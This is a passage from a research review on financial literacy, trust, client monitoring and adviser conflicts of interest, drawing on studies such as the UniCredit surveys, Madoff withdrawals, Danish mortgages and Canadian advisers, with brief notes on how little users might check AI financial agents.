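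Debbich explains his result with a model like Calcagno and Monticone's, except that the adviser's penalty for a bad recommendation equals the client's loss multiplied by the probability that she knows which product suits her. Suppose a product would leave her €1,000 worse off. The adviser's expected penalty is €900 if she is 90% likely to know the right product, and €500 if she is guessing and has a 50% chance of being right. If he earns an extra €700 by selling the product, he will sell it only to a client who is guessing. Such a client doesn't ask for advice because she knows he would do this.

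### Older people and the choice of helper

People who avoid professional advisers may still get help from relatives or friends. Kim and colleagues counted both kinds of help when they surveyed 1,594 Americans over 50 about money management in 2016, and found that only 28% received any. Financial literacy had no measurable effect on whether people got help, but it affected whom they asked. Among those who had help, people who scored one standard deviation higher on financial literacy, or about one more correct answer out of three, were about 7% more likely to get it from outside their family and friends.

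To rule out that advisers had taught their clients, Kim and colleagues used whether people had taken an economics class in school to predict their financial literacy, and the result held. It was stronger among people with above-median savings. Fewer people with savings below the median have enough money to interest an adviser.

About 60% of those with help named a financial professional first, and 19% named a child or a child's spouse. Relatives seldom earn a commission, but they may not know much about pensions. Of the 270 people who named a professional first, only ten also mentioned a relative or friend, so most did not report a second person who might have caught a mistake.

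This study's finding on supposedly free advice, whose cost sellers usually recover through commissions, deserves little weight. *How Cognitive Ability and Financial Literacy Shape the Demand for Financial Advice* (Kim, Maurer and Mitchell, 2019) reported that people with higher literacy were less likely to accept such advice, but the 2021 version reports that they were more likely to. Only 12% of advised respondents said they had received it, so a change of method could easily reverse the result.

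### When advice is free and immediate

An online experiment found the opposite of what most of these surveys found. In *Asking for Help*, Hung and Yoong (2010) asked members of the American Life Panel, a sample of American households, to divide a hypothetical portfolio among investments. Some received no advice, some received it without asking, and others could choose whether to see it. Burke and Hung report in *Trust and Financial Advice* that 65% of participants opted for the advice, which was free.

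The people who chose advice were less capable with money than those who declined it. *Asking For Help* (2012), the later version of the paper, reports that those who chose advice still ended up with better portfolios. Advice people had not asked for made no difference.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the experiment removed most of the obstacles that keep people with little knowledge away from advisers. They didn't have to find or pay an adviser, have enough money to interest one, or admit to a stranger how little they knew. The money was also imaginary, so they risked nothing by taking bad advice.

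In most respects, using an AI assistant on a phone is more like taking part in this experiment than like attending an appointment at an Italian bank. If the explanation is right, AI will attract many people with low financial literacy who never consulted a human adviser. The experiment doesn't show whether they would go on to delegate decisions, because participants only received advice. It also used imaginary money, though real money may not feel very different to someone tapping a button.

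The good results may not carry over to real workplace pensions either. Hung and Yoong found little evidence that plan members who took advice managed their pensions better, though they could not rule out that members sought advice because their pensions were already in poor shape.

### Trust

In the UniCredit survey, trust predicted delegation much more strongly than literacy did. Calcagno and Monticone found that one step up the scale of trust in the adviser raised the likelihood of relying mainly on him by 8.6 percentage points, and of letting him decide everything by another 2.6. About five more correct answers on the literacy test would offset that one step.

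Trust was also unrelated to literacy, and it raised delegation equally among customers with high and low literacy scores. Some customers who could have recognized a bad investment therefore left the decision to an adviser they saw little reason to check. Surveys designed to identify only clients who know little about finance will miss these customers.

Customers of more than twenty years trusted their advisers slightly less than newcomers did, so long experience with the bank did not explain the trust. It is also uncertain whether trust causes delegation, because people may come to trust an adviser they already depend on. Calcagno and Monticone tried to separate these two explanations using regional differences in trust in banks and in civic participation, but these differences predicted individual trust too weakly to settle the question.

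Georgarakos and Inderst reached a different conclusion from Eurobarometer surveys of European Union countries. According to Debbich's summary of their work, trust in advice mattered only for people with little financial literacy, and in their model well-informed investors disregard advice altogether. The two results may be compatible. Georgarakos and Inderst were explaining who owns stocks, and a person who understands the stock market doesn't need to trust advice to enter it. The Italian survey asked about delegation only among people who already held risky assets. Trust may bring less knowledgeable people into the market and then lead investors of all kinds to delegate their decisions.

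Burke and Hung found in American survey and experimental data that people who trust financial institutions are more likely to seek out and use advisers. The Center for Retirement Research's *Trusting Souls Want Financial Advice* reports that they are also more likely to be satisfied with the service. Their satisfaction could reflect trust as easily as good service, because advice is a credence good, meaning that clients have trouble judging its quality even after they receive it. High ratings for an AI agent could also reflect users' trust rather than the agent's quality.

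Many people who ask for advice say they keep some control over the decision. Burke and Hung cite a 2007 survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they would follow professional advice only if it fitted their own ideas, and another tenth said they would not follow it at all. Following only advice that fits their own ideas protects people from unwelcome recommendations, but not from an adviser who has learned what they want to hear.

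### After Madoff

Bernard Madoff's fraud, exposed when his son turned him in to the authorities in December 2008, gave researchers a rare chance to observe what happens when trust suddenly disappears. Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, had been paying old investors with new investors' money. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used court records to locate more than 10,000 distinct victims. They compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients lived near few, before and after the fraud came to light.

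In areas with one standard deviation more Madoff victims per head, clients withdrew an additional 4.9% of the money their advisers managed. These withdrawals totaled about $363 billion nationwide. The victims' own losses, later estimated at $10 billion to $17 billion, were less than 5% of that. Nearly all the money belonged to people Madoff had not defrauded and came out of firms unconnected to him.

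At least 27% of the money withdrawn went into bank deposits, so people missed part of the recovery in stocks that followed. Gurun and colleagues found no sign that the money had returned after four years. Advisers with clients in the affected areas were over 40% more likely to close.

The fraud came to light during a financial crisis that hit some of the same places, such as Florida, so the crisis could also explain the effect. But the effect remained when Gurun and colleagues allowed for local house prices and compared areas of similar age, wealth and religious makeup. It was also concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, and many of the victims were Jewish. The rise in deposits faded within about ten miles of a bank branch. Both findings suggest that people were reacting to what had happened to someone they knew or might have known, because national news coverage reached all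 areas and would not have produced such a local effect.

Clients were somewhat selective, withdrawing most from the firms most like Madoff's, which pooled clients' money and offered no financial planning. Firms that did offer planning kept more of their clients, as the theory in *Money Doctors* predicts. But those clients may have stayed without checking anything, since a client can enjoy meeting her planner every year without learning whether her investments exist.

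This suggests that users of AI agents could go from overseeing them very little to leaving them, and that few would examine their own accounts first. A scandal at one company would drive away customers of honest competitors, especially people who heard about it from a friend who lost money.

### Which groups score low

Financial literacy scores differ more by education than by sex. *Age, gender, and financial literacy in Japan* analyzed the scores of 23,788 people, allowing for differences in income, savings and occupation. University graduates scored 2.2 points higher than people with a high school education or less, while women scored 0.6 points lower than men. Scores also rose with income and savings, and with age until they fell among the oldest people.

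The American survey of people over 50 shows the decline. Kim and colleagues found that average scores on the standard three-question test in 2016 were 2.24 for people in their sixties, 1.96 for those in their seventies and 1.88 for those over 80. These are different people tested in one year, so the gap reflects differences between generations as well as aging.

*Financial capability and economic well-being of older Americans* cites research showing that as older adults' scores on tests of financial knowledge fall, their ratings of their own knowledge stay about the same. In Kim and colleagues' survey, older respondents who took no advice were more likely than younger ones who took none to say they were confident enough to manage alone.

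Other older people delegate decisions. In Tang and Hu's data, the likelihood of delegating rose by 3.7 points with each step up in age group, usually ten years. It rose by 5.3 points among investors who did poorly on the test and only 1.9 among those who did well. Older people with little financial knowledge are thus the clearest case of a group that delegates and would struggle to judge the results. Sex is a much weaker predictor. Women were more likely to delegate in the Italian survey, but Tang and Hu found no clear difference between the sexes.

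### People without savings

Most of this evidence comes from people who had money to invest. UniCredit surveyed only customers with at least €10,000 at the bank, and asked only those with risky assets about delegation. Each additional correct answer made customers about 4.5 points more likely to hold such assets, so many of the least knowledgeable were never asked about delegation. More than half of Tang and Hu's investors were over 55, and more than half had a college degree. In Kim and colleagues' survey, by contrast, half of the respondents had no more than about $2,100 in wealth outside their homes.

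The tests measure financial literacy only roughly, even for the people who took them. UniCredit asked customers what would happen to the buying power of money that earns 2% a year when inflation is also 2%. Only 34% answered correctly, compared with about 60% on a similar question in a national Italian survey, although the bank's customers were richer and better educated. Calcagno and Monticone suspect that many misread the question. When they scored people only on interest and diversification, most of the effects of literacy became too small to distinguish from chance.

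A survey also cannot show what would have happened to the same person without an adviser. People choose advisers for reasons that researchers don't observe, such as a divorce, an inheritance or a relative's recommendation. To separate the effect of advice from those reasons, researchers need a change that clients did not choose. For example, the Oregon pension plan that Chalmers and Reuter studied stopped offering brokers to new members.

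The people missing from these data matter more for AI agents than they did for human advisers, who mostly had no interest in them. A household with $300 in the bank has no portfolio to delegate, but an agent could help it time bills, avoid overdrafts and compare loans. The nearest evidence on such households is the finding that people with less knowledge were more likely to seek debt counseling, often after losing income.

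## How closely households watch their money

Clients who rely on an adviser can still check his work. In *To trust is good, but to control is better*, Calcagno, Giofré and Urzì-Brancati used the 2007 UniCredit survey to study 992 customers who held risky assets and either consulted an adviser or delegated to one. About 74% did not check on their adviser in either of the two ways the survey could detect.

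About 23% of customers met their adviser at least once a month, which Calcagno and colleagues treat as direct monitoring. They count asking the bank about other institutions' products as seeking a second opinion, and 7% had done this at some point. Fewer than 4% did both.

These measures are rough, and the 74% probably overstates the neglect. A customer who saw her adviser every three months and read every statement at home would count as not checking. Monthly meetings don't prove that a customer was checking either, since they could be friendly chats or sales pitches. A customer who asked UniCredit about a competitor's fund may have got her "second opinion" from the adviser who gave her the first.

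Customers who distrusted their advisers tended to make the final decision themselves, as Calcagno and Monticone also found. Among those who took advice, trust had no measurable effect on checking, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

Among customers who took advice but made their own decisions, Calcagno and colleagues found that confidence mattered more than financial literacy to whether they checked. Customers who rated their own financial ability one step higher on a five-point scale were about 13 percentage points more likely to use at least one form of checking, while scores on the eight-question literacy test made no clear difference. The scores did affect how customers checked. Each additional correct answer made monthly meetings about 18 points more likely. Customers with three or fewer correct answers were 13 points less likely than the rest to meet monthly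 and 8.5 points more likely to have sought a second opinion.

The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. If each correct answer added 18 points, three more would add over 50, yet only 23% of all advised customers met their adviser monthly. Calcagno and colleagues also used predicted literacy, as the earlier analysis of this survey did, and their predictors, regional scores and school performance, were weak. The pattern did hold in some sensible checks. Frequent traders need more meetings, but adjusting for this reduced the 18 points only to about 17. Customers with higher scores were also more likely to be dissatisfied with their adviser, as one would expect if they were finding faults.

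The finding on second opinions disappeared when Calcagno and colleagues added customers who delegated. That leaves no good evidence that people who know little and hand over the decision make up for their lack of knowledge by asking someone else.

Calcagno and colleagues think confident clients check more because they are more aware that advisers can be biased. Confident clients may also expect to recognize a fault if they see one. Under the checking inequality described earlier, either belief would make a check seem more worthwhile. But confidence and test scores were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.33, so some of the clients who checked were not very good at it.

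### How often investors look

Login records show how often people look at their savings online. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) uses daily login counts from Sweden's Premium Pension system, in which people invest 2.5% of their pay in funds they choose. The system had 5.3 million members by 2004. On an average day between early 2002 and late 2004, it recorded about 10,900 logins, or roughly one for every 500 members. About a tenth of the logins led to a change of investments.

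Members checked their accounts more often when they had reason to expect good news. When the Swedish stock index stood 1% above its average for the previous four days, look-ups rose by just over 1%. At Vanguard, a large American fund company, logins rose by about 5% after an equivalent rise in the American market. Karlsson and colleagues call this the ostrich effect. Investors already know roughly from the news how the market has done, and they put off finding out exactly how their own money has done when the answer is likely to be bad.

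Investors vary widely in how often they check their accounts, which total logins don't show. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) followed 100,000 individual retirement accounts at Vanguard through 2007 and 2008. The sample was limited to people who received no quarterly statements by mail, so logins were a fairly complete record of their attention. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years, about once every three weeks, and traded on one day. A quarter logged in on 11 days or fewer, and 2.7% never did, while 4.2% logged in on more than half of all trading days. Men and wealthier people logged in more than others.

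Logins dropped by 9.5% on the day after a market fall. They also dropped when investors expected turbulence. People who held only bonds did the opposite and looked more often when stocks were down, which suggests that investors were avoiding bad news about their own money and had not simply lost interest in finance. The avoidance had limits. Very large falls, of more than about 3% in a day, tended to bring people back, and many logged in during the crash of late 2008. (Sicherman and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of a small group of survey respondents found mixed results.)

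An agent's mistakes would therefore be easiest to miss in a mildly falling market, because fewer users would be looking and those who did could blame the market for a lower balance. Logging in is also a weak check, since Vanguard's customers saw a summary of their balances.

People who ignore a retirement account would not necessarily ignore an AI agent. Most of these accounts held mutual funds that needed little supervision, and nobody was making new decisions for the owner every day. Not looking may even have helped some owners avoid selling at the bottom, since Sicherman and colleagues found that people who avoided their accounts in falling markets also traded less in them. An agent that buys and sells every morning gives its user more reason to watch. It can also send her a message each time it acts, though she may tire of these messages, as users do of repeated approval prompts. Records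 of how people supervise AI agents, which a later section covers, are better evidence of how closely users will watch them than retirement account logins are.

### Mortgages left unrefinanced

Inattention to an expensive mortgage is harder to defend. In *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020) studied about 615,000 Danish households with fixed-rate mortgages between 2009 and 2017, when the rate on new mortgages fell from almost 5% to below 2%. Denmark makes it unusually easy to swap an old mortgage for a cheaper one. As long as borrowers don't take out extra cash, they can switch without a credit check, even if they owe more than the house is worth, and can add the fees to the loan. Banks also have a reason to suggest the switch, because they earn a fee for arranging it.

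For each household, Andersen and colleagues calculated how far rates had to fall before refinancing made sense, allowing for fees and the chance that rates would soon fall further. Four years after mortgages passed that point, about half were still in place. By switching promptly, households could have saved an average of 0.98% of the mortgage each year, but they saved 0.55%. The difference was about 2,700 kroner, or $400, a year. That was 0.58% of income for the average household and 1.18% for the poorest fifth.

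A household could be slow to refinance for two reasons, which produce different patterns in the data. A household that follows interest rates but dreads the paperwork will wait until the saving is large, then refinance whenever the saving reaches that level. One that seldom thinks about its mortgage may ignore a large saving and then accept a smaller one years later. In 35% of refinancings, the household had already passed up a better opportunity. In one version of the model that Andersen and colleagues fitted to the data, 84% of households did not consider refinancing in a typical quarter. The others behaved as if the effort would cost them about $1,700 on top of the fees.

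Middle-aged and wealthy households tended to treat the effort as a large burden. Older, poorer and less educated households were more likely not to consider whether to act. Wealthy households will eventually act if the saving grows large enough, but a bigger saving has little effect on households that aren't looking.

Nobody was deceiving these borrowers. The data show when they acted but not when they noticed they were overpaying, and some may have known for years. Still, their situation resembles that of someone with a mediocre agent. They see their mortgage payment regularly, but the bill doesn't show what a new mortgage would cost, so each payment looks normal.

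The Danish figures also show how much an agent could help such people. Software that tracked interest rates every day would always check whether refinancing made sense.

### Knowledge and confidence in old age

Older Danish borrowers obtained about 60% of the savings available to them, compared with about 75% for the age group that did best. One possible reason is that financial knowledge declines late in life, as seen in the American survey of people over 50. Finke, Howe and Huston (2017), in *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy*, found that Americans' financial literacy scores fell steadily after 60, but their confidence in their financial decisions did not. ThinkAdvisor's *Cognitive declines + increased confidence = financial mistakes* (2016) reports that more than 3,850 people in the study answered 16 questions on basic finance, borrowing, investing and insurance. Average scores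 fell by half between the ages of 65 and 85, according to Newswise.

This too compared different generations, but Finke and colleagues doubt that generational differences explain the gap, because scores fell with age at nearly the same rate among men, stockowners and college graduates. Studies that followed the same people over time found a slower decline. Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Gender Gap in Financial and Health Literacy Close*, tested 1,075 older people in the Chicago area every year for up to 12 years. At the start, they were 81 on average and answered about 70% of the questions on finance and health correctly. Scores fell by about one percentage point a year, with declines in 87% of participants. At that rate, a score of 70% would take 35 years to halve.

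*Age Related Change in Financial Literacy* (Best and Mooney, 2025) used answers to the standard three questions from 564 Americans surveyed seven times over 17 years. Knowledge held steady through middle and later adulthood and declined only among the oldest. Three questions can miss a lot, but the two studies together suggest that a typical 68-year-old has not yet lost much. People in their eighties are the greater concern, and they may have been managing money competently for decades.

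The evidence on confidence is less consistent. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* cites research in which the share of people with high confidence but low scores rose by 20% between ages 60 and 85. In *Age, gender, and financial literacy in Japan*, older people, particularly men, rated their own knowledge higher than middle-aged people did but scored lower. However, *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes some studies in which older people were better than younger ones at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

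In the Italian findings, confident clients check more. If confidence does last longer than knowledge, an older client may go on reviewing her account as carefully as ever while recognizing fewer of the faults in it. Her family may be wrongly reassured when they see her going through the statements.

Statistics on financial abuse only partly show how often this kind of oversight fails. *Financial Decision‐Making, Financial Literacy, and Cognitive Function* cites an analysis of 52 studies from 24 countries, which estimated that 6.8% of older adults, or about 75 million people a year, experience financial exploitation. It also cites an estimate that annual losses in the United States total $2.9 billion. Surveys miss exploitation that nobody has noticed, and official records also miss cases that nobody reported. The totals also don't show how long losses continued before anyone found out, which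 matters a great deal for an agent that can repeat the same harmful transaction every month.

### How soon a bad choice shows

The kind of decision matters as well as the person making it. The table sorts common household decisions by how long a bad choice usually takes to show.

| Decision | When a bad choice shows | What the household notices | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills and moving money | Days or weeks | A late notice, a double payment, an overdraft fee | A small charge that recurs every month |
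| Taking out a loan or mortgage | Months | Payments that strain the budget | A cheaper loan it could have had |
| Buying insurance | At a claim, if there is one | A refused or reduced payout | A gap in coverage that no claim has tested |
| Investing for retirement | Decades | Less money than it had planned for | What a cheaper or better fund would have earned |
| Deciding how to draw a pension | Years | Savings that run low | A higher income it could have chosen |

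Suppose an agent pays a $150 electricity bill twice. The user can spot the mistake without knowing anything about finance, and if she checks her account every three weeks, she will probably see it in time to get the money back. A $9 subscription she never wanted is harder to spot, but it also appears on the statement.

Now suppose the agent borrows $10,000 for her over five years at 11%, when another lender would have charged 9%. She pays about $217 a month instead of $208, or roughly $590 more over the five years. If $217 fits her budget, nothing will seem wrong. She could learn more about the agent's choice from one quote from the other lender than from all 60 monthly bills.

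People may hold an insurance policy for years without learning how well it covers them. If 5% of policyholders claim each year, and everyone is equally likely to, about half will still not have claimed after 13 years. If an agent saved them $200 a year by choosing a policy with a serious gap, that half would think it had chosen well. Those who did claim would learn about the gap only after it had cost them money.

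People get slow feedback on retirement decisions and have few chances to correct a mistake. Boyle and colleagues cite two examples, when to claim Social Security (the American state pension) and whether to take a workplace pension as a lump sum or as regular income. Many people make these choices only once, so they can't apply what they learn to a later one. By the time a poor choice becomes obvious, they may also be less able to work out what went wrong.

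Looking more often helps mainly with payments, because the user can spot errors using what she already knows, such as how many payments she owes the electric company. To judge loans and investments, she would still need something to compare them with, and to judge insurance, she would still need to know what the policy excludes.

This is a problem for anyone who tests an agent on small tasks first. A user who sees her agent pay bills correctly for a year has good evidence that it can pay bills. She may then trust it with her pension, although she has learned almost nothing about how well it chooses funds and won't get comparable evidence once it starts.

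## What happened to clients who could not judge their advisers

A human adviser can also win trust by getting easy things right first. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, tested how well this works in an online experiment with 1,274 people in Australia. Each participant watched short videos in which the same two advisers gave opposite advice on four topics: paying off debt, diversification, index fund fees and combining retirement accounts. On each topic, one adviser was right and the other wrong, and the participant chose whose advice to follow. Each correct choice earned an entry in a A$50 prize draw. The advisers were actors, and the researchers reshot the videos until every actor gave each piece of advice in exactly the same words.

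*First Impressions Matter* (2016), the published version of the study, found that participants followed an adviser more often if he gave good advice before bad. If an adviser agreed with a participant on a straightforward question early on, the participant rated him as more competent and trustworthy. She was then more likely to accept his advice on a complicated question, even though another adviser on the same screen was giving the opposite advice. A second opinion is little protection for someone who chooses between the two based on whom she trusts.

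A follow-up by the same team, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, offers an explanation. Suppose a client thinks that her adviser is good with probability λ. A good adviser gives correct advice with probability s and a bad one with probability 1 − s. When she hears advice that she knows to be correct, she should raise her estimate to

sλ / (sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ)).

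If s is 0.75 and her estimate starts at 50%, one correct answer to an easy question raises it to 75%. If he then advises her on something she doesn't understand, her estimate should stay at 75%, because she can't tell whether the advice is good. A client with confirmation bias instead counts the advice as good because it came from someone she already thinks well of. Three such recommendations raise her estimate to almost 99%, even if all three were bad. If he had got the easy question wrong, the same three recommendations would have convinced her that he was useless.

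In the new experiment, almost two-thirds of participants made choices that fitted this biased pattern. Similarly, a user who trusts her agent because it pays her bills correctly may count each fund it picks for her pension as further proof that it is good at its job.

Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, told UNSW BusinessThink that the experiment shows advisers could manipulate clients this way, not that they do. Participants also had only a small prize at stake. In real meetings, however, people have trusted advisers who served them badly. Agnew and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Australia's securities regulator recruited consumers to report on their meetings with advisers. Over 80% said they trusted their adviser, but only 5% had received good advice by objective ratings.

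Clients may judge advisers partly by how much the advisers resemble them. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews a study by Stolper and Walter of a German savings bank that assigned clients to advisers at random. Men were more likely to follow recommendations from male advisers and from advisers close to their own age. Women were more likely to follow recommendations from advisers who shared their marital or parental status. These traits have little to do with skill, though an adviser who shares them may understand the client's needs a little better.

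### Advisers who met a mystery shopper

Account records show what a client bought, but usually not whether the adviser suggested it or the client asked for it. Researchers can observe the advice directly by sending trained people to pose as customers. Because the researchers decide what these customers say they own and want, they can compare the adviser's recommendation with both.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent such auditors to American financial advisers. Each auditor presented one of several investment strategies, chosen at random. Some said they had all their money in their employer's stock, which is risky because one bankruptcy could take both job and savings. An adviser could easily improve on this and earn fees by selling the replacements. Others said they chased returns by moving into whichever funds had done well lately, which hurts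 the customer but earns the adviser fees on every move. Another group already held a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, so the best advice was to leave it alone, which earns an adviser very little. A comparison group held bank deposits and wanted higher returns.

Advisers corrected customers' mistakes when the correction would bring in fees. They encouraged return chasing and tried to move index fund owners into more expensive actively managed funds. The customers with the best portfolios therefore had the most to lose by asking for advice. Advisers gave useful advice when their interests matched the customer's.

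The auditors were not much better than real clients at rejecting advisers for biased advice. According to Agnew and colleagues, a large majority said they would use the advisers they had met, although they knew the advice had often been biased.

A similar study of life insurance in India, by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, found that agents tended to recommend the products that paid the highest commissions. But Reuter and Schoar report that the agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs when correcting them would have earned a higher commission, perhaps because agreeing with a customer is a safer way to make a sale. Some agents may also have misunderstood the products themselves. In a survey of 32 of them, many seemed to be wrong about the relative value of whole life insurance, which combines insurance with savings, and term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within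 a set period.

Women sometimes get worse advice than men. In the American audit, conflicts of interest seemed to affect female customers more. Bhattacharya and co-authors sent men and women to advisers in Hong Kong and found that the advisers were more likely to tell women than men to buy individual stocks and avoid investing abroad. Caution can't justify that advice, because a less diversified portfolio is riskier. Reuter and Schoar suggest that advisers often see women as less financially savvy. If so, women who know a great deal about investing could get worse advice too, at least until they show their knowledge.

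Honest advisers may struggle to drive out less scrupulous ones. In a statement to Congress, Schoar argued that when many customers know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can lure them away with exaggerated claims.

These audits covered sales conversations, and the auditors did not have their own savings at stake. The audits show what advisers recommend to strangers, which may differ from what they do for long-term clients.

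### Advisers with misconduct records

In the United States, anyone can look up an adviser's disciplinary history in BrokerCheck, a public database run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the database's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, final regulatory penalties and criminal convictions. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that were pending or rejected.

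By this definition, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About a quarter of complaints concerned unsuitable investments, and about a third concerned misleading statements or omissions of key facts. The median settlement was $40,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to $550,000.

Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, even compared with colleagues in the same firm and county. Of the advisers still working who had at least one offense, 27% had two or more. If misconduct were a matter of bad luck, only about 2% would have.

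Employers do punish misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year, but 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. Their new firms tended to employ more advisers with misconduct records, and firms with more of these advisers were less likely to dismiss people for new offenses. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

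Misconduct was more common in counties with fewer college graduates and more people over 65. The yearly misconduct rate averaged 0.6% nationally. It was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties where the share of older people was 10 points higher, and 0.19 points lower where the share of graduates was 10 points higher. Rich counties also had more misconduct, perhaps because there was more money to take. Firms with ordinary retail clients had more offenders than firms that served only the wealthy or institutions. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't know that disciplinary records exist or can't interpret them, and that other firms attract better-informed customers by avoiding misconduct.

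The records cover only the offenses that somebody caught, so they cannot show where harm goes unnoticed. In principle, counties with older and less educated residents could have higher recorded rates because people there are better at catching advisers. Egan and colleagues checked this by separating cases that customers started from cases that firms or regulators started. Both kinds were more common in these counties, so differences in how readily customers complain do not explain the pattern. If clients there notice less misconduct than clients elsewhere, the true difference in misconduct rates is larger than the recorded one.

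Public records could have helped clients avoid much of this harm, but few households could analyze them, and no company turned them into a simple rating. Reuter and Schoar cite work by Dimmock and Gerken, who used the disclosures that American investment firms must file with the government to predict which firms would commit fraud. An investor who skipped the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the losses.

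Some clients who hire an adviser with a misconduct record know about the record. *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors* (Gervais and Thanassoulis, 2025) models a market in which every client knows advisers' records and would prefer a clean adviser at the same price. Clients compete for clean advisers until these cost so much more that an adviser with a record is just as good a deal. The higher price gives advisers a reason to keep their records clean, but fund companies in the model can raise the commissions they pay advisers enough to offset it. When regulators get somewhat better at catching misconduct, fund companies raise commissions and the amount of misconduct stays the same. Misconduct falls only when detection is good enough to make those commissions too expensive.

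This model explains how misconduct could persist among informed clients. It less easily explains why misconduct is concentrated where people are older and less educated. That pattern fits better with the idea that some clients never check.

### Trades the bank suggested

Even without misconduct, banks can profit from clients who rely on their advice. Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer matched the trading records of 328 German bank clients with a survey of how much those clients trusted and relied on their advisers. According to Reuter and Schoar, clients who relied more on advice traded in larger volumes, bought more of the products that earned advisers extra sales incentives, and brought the bank more revenue. Some clients may have relied on advisers more because they already wanted to trade a lot, but that would not readily explain why they favored the products with sales incentives.

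A Swiss study by Hoechle, Ruenzi, Schaub and Schmid compares advised and unadvised trades by the same people, which removes most of the doubt about whether the results reflect the kind of person who chooses advice. Between 2002 and 2005, 1,095 clients of one bank made 4,297 trades initiated by an adviser and 13,133 that they initiated themselves. The advised trades did worse, but clients went on making them. In related work on the same bank, the researchers found that advised trades were also more profitable for the bank.

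The average client made about four advised trades and twelve of her own in three and a half years, too few to reveal a pattern. The bank had records of all 17,000 trades, so it could have learned which advice was costing its clients money, but it earned more from that advice.

The advised trades did make clients' portfolios more diversified, and they reduced the common tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. A client who checked her portfolio for signs of good advice would therefore have found some.

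Some German banks' trading desks sold stocks to the banks' own retail customers. Fecht, Hackethal and Karabulut, who inferred these sales from central bank data, found that the banks were more likely to make them when a stock was hard to sell elsewhere. The stocks sold this way tended to do badly afterwards.

All of these figures are old. European Union rules that took effect in November 2007 made firms collect information about their clients, offer them only suitable products and disclose fees. Most of the German data predates those rules, and Reuter and Schoar know of no study that measured whether the rules improved advice.

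### Advisers who followed their own advice

In Canada, a client who suspected her adviser of chasing commissions would usually have been reassured to see how he invested his own savings. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses the accounts of nearly half a million clients of two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013, and the personal accounts of 3,276 of the firms' advisers. The advisers earned commissions and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first.

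The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and chose expensive, actively managed ones. The funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% that their clients paid. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have from passive investments with similar risk. On the average client's account of C$55,300, that comes to about C$1,660 a year.

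Several facts suggest that advisers didn't buy these funds only to persuade clients to do the same. Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them. Advisers with large portfolios, who would have lost the most money by pretending, invested even more like their clients. Advisers also kept buying expensive funds and chasing returns after they left the industry. And the average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients, because where his choices differed from theirs, he favored even more expensive funds.

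Advisers also passed their habits on to their clients. Clients whose advisers chased returns tended to do the same, and when an adviser died or retired, his clients' investments changed after they moved to a new adviser. Clients of the tenth of advisers whose own portfolios had performed worst earned 1.6 percentage points less a year than clients of the tenth whose portfolios had performed best. A companion study of four Canadian firms, by Foerster and co-authors, found that the choice of adviser explained much more about how much risk a client took than her age, income or stated tolerance for risk did.

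Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest. Advisers in other firms or countries may be less sincere, and a firm could profit by hiring people who honestly believe in expensive funds. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests.

Still, the Canadian results suggest that the advisers in the American audit may have been sincere. An adviser who believed in active management would also tell a customer to sell her employer's stock and try to talk her out of index funds. The audit shows that the advice benefited the advisers financially, but it can't show that they gave it for that reason. The German trading desks are harder to excuse, since a bank that sells customers its own unwanted stocks can hardly believe, as the customers do, that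 those stocks are worth buying.

The advisers' motive affects which protections would help clients. The Canadian clients would not have learned what their advisers believed from a disclosure of commissions, and a ban on commissions would not have changed those beliefs. An AI agent with no commission and no bad intent could do as much damage as these advisers did, and it would pass any test for dishonesty.

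Researchers found the Canadian advisers' mistake by looking at their personal accounts. An AI agent has no such accounts, but researchers can test it on thousands of invented customers at very little cost and compare its recommendations with a cheap diversified portfolio. That would reveal a pattern of expensive recommendations, whether it came from an error or from the seller's instructions.

### What clients would have done without an adviser

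All the evidence so far suggests that many clients would be better off without their advisers. The best evidence that some clients would not be better off comes from Chalmers and Reuter's study of a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. For most of the study period, members could choose among four investment companies, one of which let them meet a broker in person. Younger, lower-paid and less educated members were more likely to choose that company, as were those who worked outside the business and economics departments.

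Chalmers and Reuter used members' characteristics to predict who would want a broker. Among those predicted to want one, they compared members who had used a broker with members who had not. This avoided unfairly comparing members who used brokers with colleagues who were happy to manage their own investments.

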